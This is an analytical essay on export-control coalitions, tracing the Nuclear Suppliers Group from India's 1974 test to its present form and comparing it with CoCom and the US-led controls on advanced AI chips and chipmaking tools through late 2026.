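Unlike sanctions, which raise the cost of pursuing a technology, supply controls make it harder to obtain. The longest-running example is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on which nuclear goods they will export and on what terms. It began with seven governments in 1975 and now has 48. India, Pakistan and North Korea all built nuclear weapons despite it, though it may have slowed some of them.

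### India's test and the London meetings

On May 18, 1974, India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from a Canadian research reactor, and the United States had supplied the reactor's heavy water. No inspectors watched the reactor, partly because Canada had agreed to supply it before the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) existed (Stewart, *Finally a functional regime*, 2025). Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy" too (National Security Archive, *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative*, 2014).

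The Non-Proliferation Treaty already forbade its members to export nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making it, unless the buyer accepted safeguards (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Export controls*, 2026). Safeguards are the inspections and accounting that the IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. A committee of exporters under Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor, had listed the goods that the clause covered. But the clause didn't cover technology such as reactor designs, and France, a major exporter, had refused to sign the treaty and stayed off the committee. American officials feared that other exporters would ignore the list if France could undercut them.

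Kissinger wanted other countries to share the work. At a staff meeting in August 1974 he said that any new nuclear state would threaten fifty other countries before it threatened the United States, and that he was reluctant to go "charging around the world, like Don Quixote". He also chose a small, quiet meeting of the most advanced suppliers over a large public conference. The United States invited Britain, Canada, France, Japan, West Germany and the Soviet Union. The Soviets exported little at the time, but they had co-sponsored the treaty and could become a large supplier.

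France was the hardest to persuade. Its diplomats didn't want to join a "cartel" of nuclear haves or to be the only non-member among treaty members. West Germany would come only if France did, and Japan was unlikely to come without France. The United States had some leverage because France depended on American enriched uranium for its civilian program. In April 1975 Kissinger also assured France that the group would decide by consensus, that its decisions would not affect existing contracts, and that its meetings would be informal and confidential. The seven governments met in London a week later.

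These assurances limited what the group could do. Canada wanted suppliers to insist on full-scope safeguards, which cover all of a buyer's nuclear sites and not just the imported items. France called this "tantamount to imposing NPT obligations", and Kissinger didn't press the point for fear of losing France. The guidelines the seven settled on in late 1975 asked buyers to promise not to make explosives, to guard their material and to accept safeguards on the listed goods. Suppliers promised "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. Earlier deals, including the French reprocessing plant for Pakistan, were left to talks between the governments concerned. George Vest, the American official who managed much of the diplomacy, told Kissinger that the guidelines closed many loopholes but couldn't stop a country from developing the technology by itself.

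### Fourteen years without a meeting

Fifteen governments had adopted the guidelines by the time the IAEA published them in February 1978. But the group held no full meetings between September 1977 and 1991. Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union wanted to keep meeting, but France still rejected full-scope safeguards and worried that more meetings would look like suppliers ganging up on developing countries. President Carter, who took office in 1977, cared most about reprocessing and started a separate international study of the nuclear fuel cycle. Joseph Nye, the official in charge of nonproliferation policy, later told Stewart that this study had put off the safeguards question indefinitely.

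The group's rules had one large gap, because its list covered goods designed for nuclear use but not dual-use goods, which also have ordinary industrial uses. Pakistan concentrated on buying dual-use goods. Britain already knew in 1976 that Pakistan might be looking for inverters to run centrifuges, but British officials did not decide to control inverter exports until the autumn of 1978. One official said it was difficult to find a balance between treating every export as suspect, which would hurt British trade, and believing whatever use the buyer stated.

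Because there were no meetings where it could raise the matter, Britain approached other governments separately. It contacted five with inverter manufacturers (the United States, West Germany, the Netherlands, France and Switzerland) and six more that might have them. It didn't approach the countries it thought could make inverters if they wished, including the Soviet Union, China, India and Pakistan itself.

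Supply controls get harder to maintain as the number of possible suppliers grows, because a buyer may need only one of them. If each government independently has a 90% chance of refusing a sale, the chance that all of them refuse is about 59% with five suppliers (0.9⁵) and about 31% with eleven. Real decisions aren't independent, since a government is more willing to refuse when its competitors do too. The main reason to have a group is to coordinate these refusals, and the suppliers lacked that coordination while Pakistan was looking for sellers.

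Britain tried again in 1981, proposing controls on centrifuge components in the Zangger Committee. The committee could deal only with goods designed for nuclear use, so the resulting measures were narrow. Only some governments controlled dual-use goods in the 1980s. Stewart thinks the suppliers would probably have coordinated these controls earlier if they had kept meeting, though members that couldn't agree on safeguards might have disagreed about inverters too.

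The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons program after the 1991 Gulf War ended the deadlock. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had bought much of what it needed as uncontrolled dual-use goods. Members met in The Hague in March 1991 and set up a working group. In April 1992, about sixteen years after Britain learned of Pakistan's search for inverters, they adopted a dual-use list, which NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* puts at 67 categories. Carlton Thorne, who chaired the working group, said that members had known about the problem before the war but that the war created support for a quick agreement.

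The members also adopted full-scope safeguards at the 1992 meeting. France was about to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its old objection no longer applied. Once every member belonged to the treaty, the rule didn't affect trade among them. It mainly affected India, Pakistan and Israel, which had never signed.

### How the group works

Members keep two lists. The first, the trigger list, covers nuclear material, reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and the technology for each. A state not recognized as a nuclear-weapon state can buy these goods only if all its nuclear activities are under safeguards. The second list covers dual-use goods, which suppliers should withhold from weapons programs and from nuclear plants outside safeguards.

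Suppose a firm in one member country wants to sell high-frequency inverters to a buyer abroad. The firm applies to its own government for a license, and officials check the buyer and the intended use. If they refuse, they notify the other members, who should then not approve the same sale without first consulting the government that refused. This makes it harder for a buyer to try one supplier after another. It also reassures the government that refused that a foreign competitor is less likely to take the lost business.

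Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group meet every year and change the rules only by consensus. At the 2025 meeting, they adjusted the specifications for turboexpanders, a type of cooling equipment. Each government can apply such changes at once or wait for the IAEA to publish them, which it does about every three years (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026). *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi, on behalf of the Chair* (2026) describes the guidelines as voluntary. No treaty binds the members to them, and the group has no formal way to punish a member that breaks them.

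In Barrett's models, agreements without penalties stay small, yet this one has grown from seven members to 48. One reason may be that most members give up little. A country that sells no enrichment plants loses nothing by promising restraint, and a country that sells nuclear goods benefits when its competitors follow the same rules. France said in 1975 that it wanted common rules to keep suppliers from bending theirs for commercial advantage. Membership also brings status and access to information. The group's growth is therefore weak evidence that members would accept a real sacrifice.

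Reitmann notes in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* that many countries outside the group follow its guidelines, partly because a 2004 UN Security Council resolution requires every state to have export controls.

### India, Pakistan and North Korea

India had most of what it needed for a bomb before the group existed. The Canadian reactor was running, and Indian engineers knew how to extract plutonium from its fuel. Suppliers could still withhold power reactors and uranium, and they did so more consistently over time. From 1992 the group's rules barred nearly all new sales unless India opened every nuclear site to inspectors. India refused, built its own reactors, kept some of them outside safeguards, and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. India's leaders chose not to test for much of the 24 years between its first test and those in 1998, so the length of that gap doesn't measure the effect of the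 controls.

The controls also failed to stop all nuclear supply to India. In 1994, two years after the new rule was adopted, Russia agreed to supply enriched uranium and a nuclear power plant, according to Stewart. Suppliers could still honor contracts from before April 1992, and Russia later justified a fuel sale on safety grounds, which the rules allowed in exceptional cases.

Suppliers denied Pakistan the French reprocessing plant and many centrifuge parts, so it relied on designs A. Q. Khan had stolen, his contacts among European manufacturers and many purchases of dual-use goods. Stewart dates Khan's transfer of the designs to 1974 and the first working centrifuges to 1978. Enriching enough uranium for a bomb took several more years, and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, about two weeks after India. Williamson's estimate of a two-year delay to the enrichment program covers only the diplomatic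 campaign up to 1981.

Khan then became a supplier. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) traces centrifuge technology from the Netherlands to Pakistan and then to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Khan's network used middlemen and workshops in several countries, and sold designs and equipment to governments that the suppliers' group would have turned away. It operated for years before American and British intelligence exposed it in 2003 and 2004. *A Resilience Framework for Understanding Illicit Nuclear Procurement Networks* argues that policymakers tend to react to such methods instead of anticipating them, because smuggling networks keep adapting.

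North Korea needed fewer imports for its first bombs. Its engineers built a small plutonium-producing reactor to an old British design whose details were public. The reactor began running in 1986, and North Korea tested a bomb twenty years later. Supply controls probably explain little of that interval, since a deal with the United States froze the reactor for about eight years of it. Khan's network gave North Korea a second route to a bomb, using enriched uranium, and in 2010 North Korean officials showed visiting American scientists a hall full of centrifuges.

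Coalition members can't make a successful outsider refuse to sell. Ellis (2001) warned in *Beyond Nonproliferation*, before the network was exposed, that traditional controls barely affected sales by "secondary" suppliers of weapons technology, among whom he included Russia, China and North Korea. Russia and China are now both members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (China joined in 2004), so the problem isn't confined to outsiders.

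### Members with friends outside the group

In September 2008 the group exempted India from its requirement for full-scope safeguards. The United States had sought the exemption as part of a broader partnership with India, which agreed to put its civilian reactors under safeguards but kept its military ones closed to inspectors. The News International's *Balancing non-proliferation and commercial interest*, a Pakistani opinion piece, says the United States pressured other members into agreeing. India received most of the trade the rule had denied it and kept its weapons. In terms of the participation condition, it got the benefit of joining without accepting the restraint.

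China has done something similar for Pakistan. When it joined the group, it already had contracts to supply reactors at Chashma, and the rules let it honor them. It later sold Pakistan two more reactors there, which it said an earlier agreement covered, and two larger ones near Karachi. The United States disputed the claim about the Chashma reactors, but the group had no means of stopping either sale. In May 2010, during this dispute, *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, a statement by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, described the country's nuclear export controls as stringent. The reactors are under safeguards, so they don't supply the weapons program directly, but Pakistan obtained them without opening its other sites to inspection.

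India and Pakistan both applied to join the group in 2016. China led a bloc that opposed India's entry at the group's meeting in Seoul that June, and China said in January 2019 that India must first sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Russia and the United States supported India. China's friendship with Pakistan explains only part of the opposition, because Switzerland and Austria were also reluctant in 2016, apparently out of concern for nonproliferation rather than for Pakistan. Both applications remained open after the 2019 plenary meeting, according to Daily Times' *29th plenary meeting*. Slovakia still supported India's membership in June 2026, according to India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*.

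The deadlock matters less to India than it would have before 2008. In July 2026, Australia agreed to sell India uranium (Dutta, 2026, *Australia Finally Agrees to Sell Uranium to India After 12 Years*). In August, India moved to open its nuclear industry to foreign reactor technology (The Express Tribune, 2026, *India opens nuclear sector to proven foreign technology*). CAPSS (2026), an Indian research institute, lists strategic legitimacy and access to advanced technology among the reasons India still wants membership. A seat would also give India a veto over Pakistan's application.

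Because the group decides by consensus, one member can block a new rule or a new participant, but the other 47 can't block one member's sale. A member that is friendly with an outsider can therefore block tighter rules and get around the existing ones. Each exception also makes the next one easier to defend, since a government that supported an exemption for India can't easily object to Chinese sales to Pakistan. The Loop's *Rebuilding nuclear credibility through fair energy access* recommends judging applicants by open technical criteria instead of geopolitical favoritism. Members would still have to agree on the criteria, knowing which applicants each version would let in.

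A friend inside the coalition doesn't always protect an outsider. The United States stopped the programs of South Korea and Taiwan, but it eased its pressure on Pakistan after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The outcome depended on whether the patron cared more about stopping the weapon or keeping the friendship. Matthew Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* argues that states are more likely to give sensitive nuclear help to countries with which they share an enemy, as China and Pakistan shared India. A member that shares an enemy with an outsider may see the outsider's progress as a benefit.

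### Delay and its limits

Supply controls can be useful even if they don't stop any weapons program. The political scientist Lisa Langdon Koch has argued that they usefully delay programs by frustrating them. Ellis also concedes that traditional controls may slow a program, make it more expensive or politically damaging, and stigmatize it.

Delay helps because programs often end for other reasons, such as a new leader, a better offer or a shortage of money. Suppose a program has a 5% chance each year of ending this way. If it needs ten years to produce a weapon, the chance that it ends first is about 40%. A two-year delay raises that to 46%, and a ten-year delay to 64%. In this example, a delay like the one Williamson estimated for Pakistan brings a modest gain, while longer delays could make a large difference. Libya bought centrifuge equipment from Khan's network and gave it up before it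 had enriched uranium for a weapon. If Libya had been able to buy a finished plant openly in the 1980s, it might have had a bomb by 2003.

The nuclear scientist R. Scott Kemp thinks these controls can no longer contain the technology. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he argues that nearly any state can build a basic centrifuge of the kind developed in the 1960s, without foreign help or goods that exporters could control. He draws on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on declassified American and British government studies. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he thinks policymakers rely too heavily on limiting access to sensitive technologies on the international market.

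*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes Kemp's estimate that a few engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that enriches enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator, and it might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014. Earlier enrichment technology needed vast amounts of electricity, which made it expensive and hard to hide.

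The United States saw this coming in 1960, when it asked its Western European allies to put centrifuge research under secrecy and export controls, according to documents from the National Security Archive. West German and Dutch researchers were then working openly on centrifuges for commercial use, and Brazil had already bought several machines, according to another National Security Archive collection. Some of the knowledge had therefore spread before the suppliers' group existed.

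But Pakistan, Libya, Iran and North Korea all relied on foreign designs or parts, which is odd if centrifuges are so easy to build. Carnegie Endowment's *Parsing Hype* (2010) describes an event where Kroenig and the nuclear analyst David Albright discussed how seldom countries build weapons programs without outside help. Kemp could answer that these governments imported because it was faster, and would have built simpler machines if necessary. Pakistan's engineers did learn to copy inverters once suppliers stopped selling them, which fits this explanation fairly well. But the explanation doesn't fit Libya well, because it made little progress even though it had bought much of its equipment.

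Both arguments may be right about different states. Controls can delay a country that needs to import, but they have much less effect on one with competent engineers and the patience to use an old design. Kemp's argument also matters for detection. Britain worked out that Pakistan was building centrifuges because it noticed what Pakistan was trying to buy. A country that makes its own parts gives no such warning, so controls that push a program toward self-sufficiency may also help to hide it.

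Kemp concludes that governments should pay more attention to why states want weapons. The record of states with the technology offers some support for this. Volpe (2015), in *Proliferation Persuasion*, notes that the handful of countries that have acquired the means to make bomb fuel have tended to delay or forgo building weapons over the past five decades. Something other than a lack of equipment must have held them back. Petrovics (2018), in *Nuclear (De)Proliferation*, found in data on countries from 1945 to 2012 that the success of efforts to reverse a program depended most on how they affected the target's sense of security. The most common coercive measures were more likely to encourage proliferation than to reverse it, presumably because a government that feels threatened wants a bomb more.

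## The US-led controls on advanced chips

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted sales to the Soviet bloc and China through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which was much broader than the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group that deals with one technology. The controls that now keep the most advanced AI chips from China have the same basic difficulty as CoCom did. The United States wants the limits most, but firms in allied countries lose many of the sales.

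### CoCom and its unequal losses

CoCom started work in Paris in 1950 and grew to 17 members: Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. The members agreed on lists of weapons, nuclear goods and industrial goods with military uses. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to a communist country had to ask the others for an exception, and any of them could block the sale. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group can't veto one another's sales in this way. But CoCom, like that group, had no binding treaty, and each government licensed and policed its own exporters.

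In December 1981 Poland's communist government imposed martial law. President Reagan responded by barring American firms from selling equipment for a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. In June 1982 he extended the ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American firms and to European firms that made turbines under American licenses. CoCom had not agreed to these bans, and the Europeans wanted the gas and the equipment orders. They also noticed that Reagan had ended the grain embargo a year earlier, so American farmers were selling to the Soviet Union while Reagan told European manufacturers to stop. Britain and France ordered their firms to deliver. Reagan lifted the ban in November, and the Soviets finished the pipeline.

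In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese firm, broke CoCom's export rules by selling a Soviet shipyard computer-controlled milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. A Norwegian arms maker, Kongsberg, supplied the controllers. The sellers falsely described the machines on export forms as simpler models, and CoCom learned of the deal only when an employee of a trading company wrote to it in 1985. The order was worth about $17 million. American estimates of the cost of tracking the quieter submarines ran into the billions, though Soviet submarines had been getting quieter for other reasons too. In 1988 Congress barred Toshiba Machine from the American market for three years, and Japan tightened its export laws.

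American pressure failed in 1982, when the United States tried to impose a rule that allied governments had rejected, but it worked in the Toshiba case, where a firm had broken a rule its own government accepted.

CoCom's members dissolved it in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia and lets each member decide for itself what to sell. When the United States restricted chip exports in 2022, it had no group in which its allies could agree on the limits and hold one another to them.

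### A supply chain with few suppliers

The US-led coalition had an unusually concentrated industry to work with. Making an AI chip requires several chokepoints, meaning inputs that only a few suppliers make and that are very hard to replace.

| Step | Main suppliers | Where they are based |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD | United States |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | United States (Siemens EDA has a German owner) |
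| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Mirrors for those machines | Zeiss | Germany |
| Older immersion lithography machines | ASML, Nikon | Netherlands, Japan |
| Machines for etching, depositing and inspecting layers | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |
| Light-sensitive coatings | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu | Japan |
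| Fabrication of advanced chips | TSMC, Samsung | Taiwan, South Korea |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |

Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Newer machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, while older ones use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light of 193 nanometers. A factory without EUV machines can still print fine patterns by exposing each layer several times, but this is slower and ruins more chips.

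A chipmaker needs every step in the table, so in principle a coalition has to deny it only one, whereas blocking Pakistan's purchases of inverters required every supplier to refuse, because one willing seller was enough. Suppose a country can't replace three of the steps, and the coalition has an independent 70% chance of denying it each one. The chance of denying it at least one is then 97% (1 − 0.3³). This overstates the coalition's strength, because a country can stockpile machines, buy finished chips through a third country or get by with older equipment.

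### How the American rules work

The Commerce Department issued the first broad controls on October 7, 2022. They required a license to sell China a chip that exceeded a limit on computing performance and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a similar chip.

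In October 2023 the department closed this gap by dropping the data condition. The main limit is now a score of 4,800. A chip's score is the number of operations it performs each second, in trillions, times the number of bits in each number it handles. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992. Chips that are very powerful for their size face lower limits, so a buyer can't combine many small ones to get around the rule. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores about 2,400 but has fast memory and runs trained models well.

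The 2022 rules also covered chipmaking. American firms needed a license to sell equipment to Chinese factories that make advanced chips, and American citizens needed one to work for them.

The foreign direct product rule extends American law to chips it would not normally cover, such as those a Taiwanese company makes for a Chinese one. If a factory uses American software or machines to make a controlled chip, the United States treats the chip as subject to its licensing, even if no American firm takes part in the sale and the chip has no American parts. A manufacturer that ignores the rule can lose access to American machines, spare parts and software. TSMC can't operate without them, so it complies. The United States had already used a version of the rule in 2020 to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Reagan's pipeline ban rested on much the same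 legal idea, but his government had less to withhold from companies that defied it.

### The Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023

American toolmakers complained that US controls barred them from sales that their Dutch and Japanese rivals could still make. In January 2023, the US, Dutch and Japanese governments reached an unpublished understanding in Washington. Japan began to require licenses for 23 types of chipmaking equipment that July, and the Netherlands did the same for its more advanced immersion machines in September. Neither country's rules named China. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*), so the new Dutch rules covered the next best machines.

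The allied controls therefore took effect nine to eleven months after the American ones, and Chinese chipmakers used the time to stockpile equipment. China's share of ASML's sales rose from about 14% in 2022 to about 36% in 2024. Chinese spending on chipmaking equipment of all kinds rose from about $28 billion to nearly $50 billion over the same period, according to the industry association SEMI. For two years the controls brought allied toolmakers more business in China, because customers expected tighter controls later. A restraint coalition that announces limits before all its members can apply them would probably cause the same rush to buy.

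In December 2024 the United States extended its foreign product rule to more chipmaking equipment but exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls. It relied on agreement with these two allies, as CoCom had.

### American policy up to December 2026

The United States has changed its policy on which chips China may buy several times. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited chip exports to most of the world, partly to prevent resale to China. The Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April and withdrew the Biden rule in May. By August it was allowing H20 sales again in return for 15% of the revenue, but Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200 in return for a 25% share.

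| Nvidia chip | Approximate score | American policy on sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| A800 | 5,000 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | Stopped in April 2025, allowed again that summer |
| H200 | 15,800 | Case by case since January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | 36,000 | Not allowed |

The H200's score is more than three times the limit the United States set in 2023. An outsider would have little idea what the limit will be in two years. Some of the increase in the limit makes sense for a policy of keeping China behind, since the best American chips had also improved.

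Policy tightened again in November 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that US officials suspect of helping China get restricted chips. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reports that officials also suspect her of spying for China, which Beijing denies. Huang has since returned to the job.

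Days after the resignation, the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access. Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers, which controls on shipping chips to China didn't prevent. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that data centers abroad that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must now identify who is using their chips. According to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need extra licenses because of the risk of diversion, and companies have 90 days to get them.

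The United States, the leading enforcer, had again put other aims ahead of enforcement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Megaspeed. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China during a trade truce. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the new rule.

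Congress wants to reduce this discretion. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. It also covers remote access. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to track the location or inventory of advanced chips abroad, a measure that some draft AI treaties also rely on. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has already stopped selling licensed H200s and told investors to expect no revenue from China.

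### The MATCH Act and its 150 days

A third bill has caused an open dispute with allies. Senators from both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, in April 2026. It would give countries such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking tools in China. If they don't, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their companies' equipment. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), from China's state news agency, instead describes the 150 days as a period in which American officials assess whether allied controls are comparable, but in both versions the United States would decide whether an ally's controls were sufficient.

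The bill covers DUV immersion machines, including many that China already has. Lithography machines need regular maintenance, parts and software updates, so cutting off servicing can weaken a factory that bought its equipment years ago. Earlier drafts would have banned ASML from servicing restricted tools, but after negotiations the bill's sponsors changed this to a requirement that ASML get American permission.

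If an ally believes the threat, it gains nothing by refusing, because its firms would lose the same sales under American law as under its own. Refusing makes sense only if the United States might back down, as Reagan did. Dutch trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma seems to have that possibility in mind. On November 26 he told parliament that the bill went "way too far" and that, if it passed, the Netherlands would ask the American administration not to enforce it (Stan 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*).

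Other European governments then joined in. Ten Dutch lawmakers submitted a motion asking their government to get the European Commission to reject the bill's reach over foreign firms. On November 30 the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". The French trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, said all EU instruments remained available but that France would not "react impulsively". Those instruments include a 2023 law that allows the EU to answer economic coercion with trade restrictions. On December 2 the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" and planned to raise it at the G20 summit in Miami. President Macron said Europe must show solidarity with a member under economic pressure. *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’* (Chen, 2026) collects these statements for the *Global Times*.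 The paper is run by the Chinese state and has an interest in making the split look wide, but most of the statements come from Reuters and Bloomberg reports.

These officials object to the United States deciding for them, but none defended unrestricted sales to China. The Netherlands has tightened its own controls several times since 2023, and Šefčovič said the EU shared the goal of preventing misuse. The Netherlands also has more to lose than the United States. Chinese customers accounted for €9.5 billion of ASML's sales in 2025, or 29.1%. Nvidia is giving up revenue too, but it has far more demand elsewhere, and American AI companies benefit if their Chinese rivals have fewer chips. The Netherlands has no AI industry of that size to benefit.

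The Dutch government tried to keep the bill out of the defense authorization act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century, but seems to have failed. On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include all three chip bills in the act. His was the last approval needed for their inclusion. By December 4, congressional leaders had not released the final text, and Congress still had to vote on it.

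If it becomes law, the MATCH Act will be a good test of whether a leading state can make its allies bear more of the burden. Even if it succeeds, it could damage the coalition. ASML can't easily defy the United States because its machines contain American parts. But a government that expects to lose control over its best firms has a reason to help them remove those parts, which would make American threats less effective in the future.

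### Pax Silica

The United States is also trying to build a larger group by consent. It launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of critical minerals, chips and AI models. About two dozen countries have joined, including Japan, South Korea, Australia and Kazakhstan, according to an August 2026 report in The Jerusalem Post. Members sign a nonbinding declaration supporting joint projects, common export controls and less dependence on adversaries, and they get access to shared investment opportunities.

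Pax Silica's membership may have grown quickly because it requires so little, as in Barrett's models and the G7's Climate Club. The State Department has considered asking for more, and drafted a letter to 35 countries warning that they could not belong to both Pax Silica and initiatives whose expectations conflict with it. The letter didn't name China, but President Xi had launched a rival World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July. Kazakhstan was then the only country known to have joined both that organization and Pax Silica.

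An ultimatum of this kind means a country can lose its membership. That raises B, the benefit of joining, only if the investments are worth more than what China offers. Kazakhstan sells minerals and borders China, so it has good reasons to stay on good terms with both sides. Pax Silica exists to help its members build more AI, and even a loyal member has promised nothing about limiting it.

### China's counter-controls

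China has chokepoints of its own. It refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals that manufacturers need for products such as strong magnets. In August 2023, a few weeks before the Dutch controls took effect, it began requiring export licenses for gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. In December 2024, the day after a new round of American chip rules, it banned exports of both metals to the United States.

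In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, China required case-by-case licenses for seven rare earths. That October it announced controls on five more and, for the first time, extended them to products that foreign companies make with Chinese rare earths. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) compares this extension to the extraterritorial control the United States has long used for semiconductors.

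These measures won China a concession. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, the United States paused a new rule that would have extended its trade blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies, and China paused the October controls for a year. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that China has since extended its pause, but only to January 10, 2027. China has also suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and related materials to the United States until January 27, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027*. The April licenses remain in force.

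China's retaliation can also hurt US allies. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, partly because its owner was on the American blacklist. China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and carmakers in several countries ran short of simple chips. Within weeks, the Dutch government suspended the order it had used to take control.

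China resembles the powerful outsider in the game-theory example, whose threat of retaliation raised the number of members a coalition needs. China can also use its short extensions to renew the threat every couple of months at almost no cost to its exporters.

### Chip output, AI computing and smuggling

The controls have most clearly limited the number of AI chips that China can make. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who ran American export controls, told Congress that Huawei could produce no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei's manufacturing partner, SMIC, had no EUV machines, so it relied on repeated exposures. Some of Huawei's chips weren't made in China. A front company had ordered around two million of their silicon dies from TSMC before TSMC discovered that they were going to Huawei.

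The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the computing performance in the AI clusters Epoch could identify, and China about 15%. Chinese companies disclose little about their clusters, so China's true share may have been larger.

Smuggling makes up part of the shortfall. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If that middle estimate and Kessler's figure are roughly right, smugglers and Huawei supplied China with chips on a similar scale, and the smuggled chips were often better.

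The Megaspeed case could be even larger. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, enough to buy 300,000 chips at roughly $40,000 for each chip and its share of a server, though perhaps only some of the chips went to China. Chinese companies also rented chips that stayed in Malaysia, which required no smuggling. Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing on December 3 that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

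The controls have also reduced some firms' sales, though the effect is less clear than critics suggest. Nvidia had about $17 billion in revenue from China in the year to January 2025, and wrote off $4.5 billion when the United States stopped sales of its H20 chip there in April 2025. It still sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips in China in the three months to October 2026. ASML expects China's share of its sales to fall from 29.1% to about 20% this year. If total sales stayed the same, that would be a loss of about €3 billion, but the share would also fall if sales elsewhere grew, and some Chinese customers had stocked up earlier.

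### Did the controls buy time or speed up substitution?

Supporters of the controls can point to how hard Chinese companies work to get around them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. In November 2026 Chinese AI companies were rushing to rent Nvidia chips abroad before the United States could stop them, which they probably wouldn't do if domestic chips were good enough. Relying on repeated DUV exposures, smuggling and rented computers also makes China pay more for each unit of computing power, even when it gets as much as it wants.

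Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, argues that limiting sales pushes Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster. ASML has a financial interest in this argument, but there is evidence for it. Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, doubled its revenue between 2022 and 2024. Chinese chip factories had preferred proven foreign machines, and the controls gave them a reason to try local ones. Engineers in Shenzhen reportedly completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025, though it had not produced working chips by the end of that year. China also advised its companies not to buy the H20, which suggests officials cared more about building a domestic industry than getting chips quickly.

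China was already trying to replace foreign chips before the American rules of 2022, and had set up a large state investment fund for the industry in 2014. Nobody can observe how far it would have got without the rules, so estimates of how much they sped up its progress are mostly guesses.

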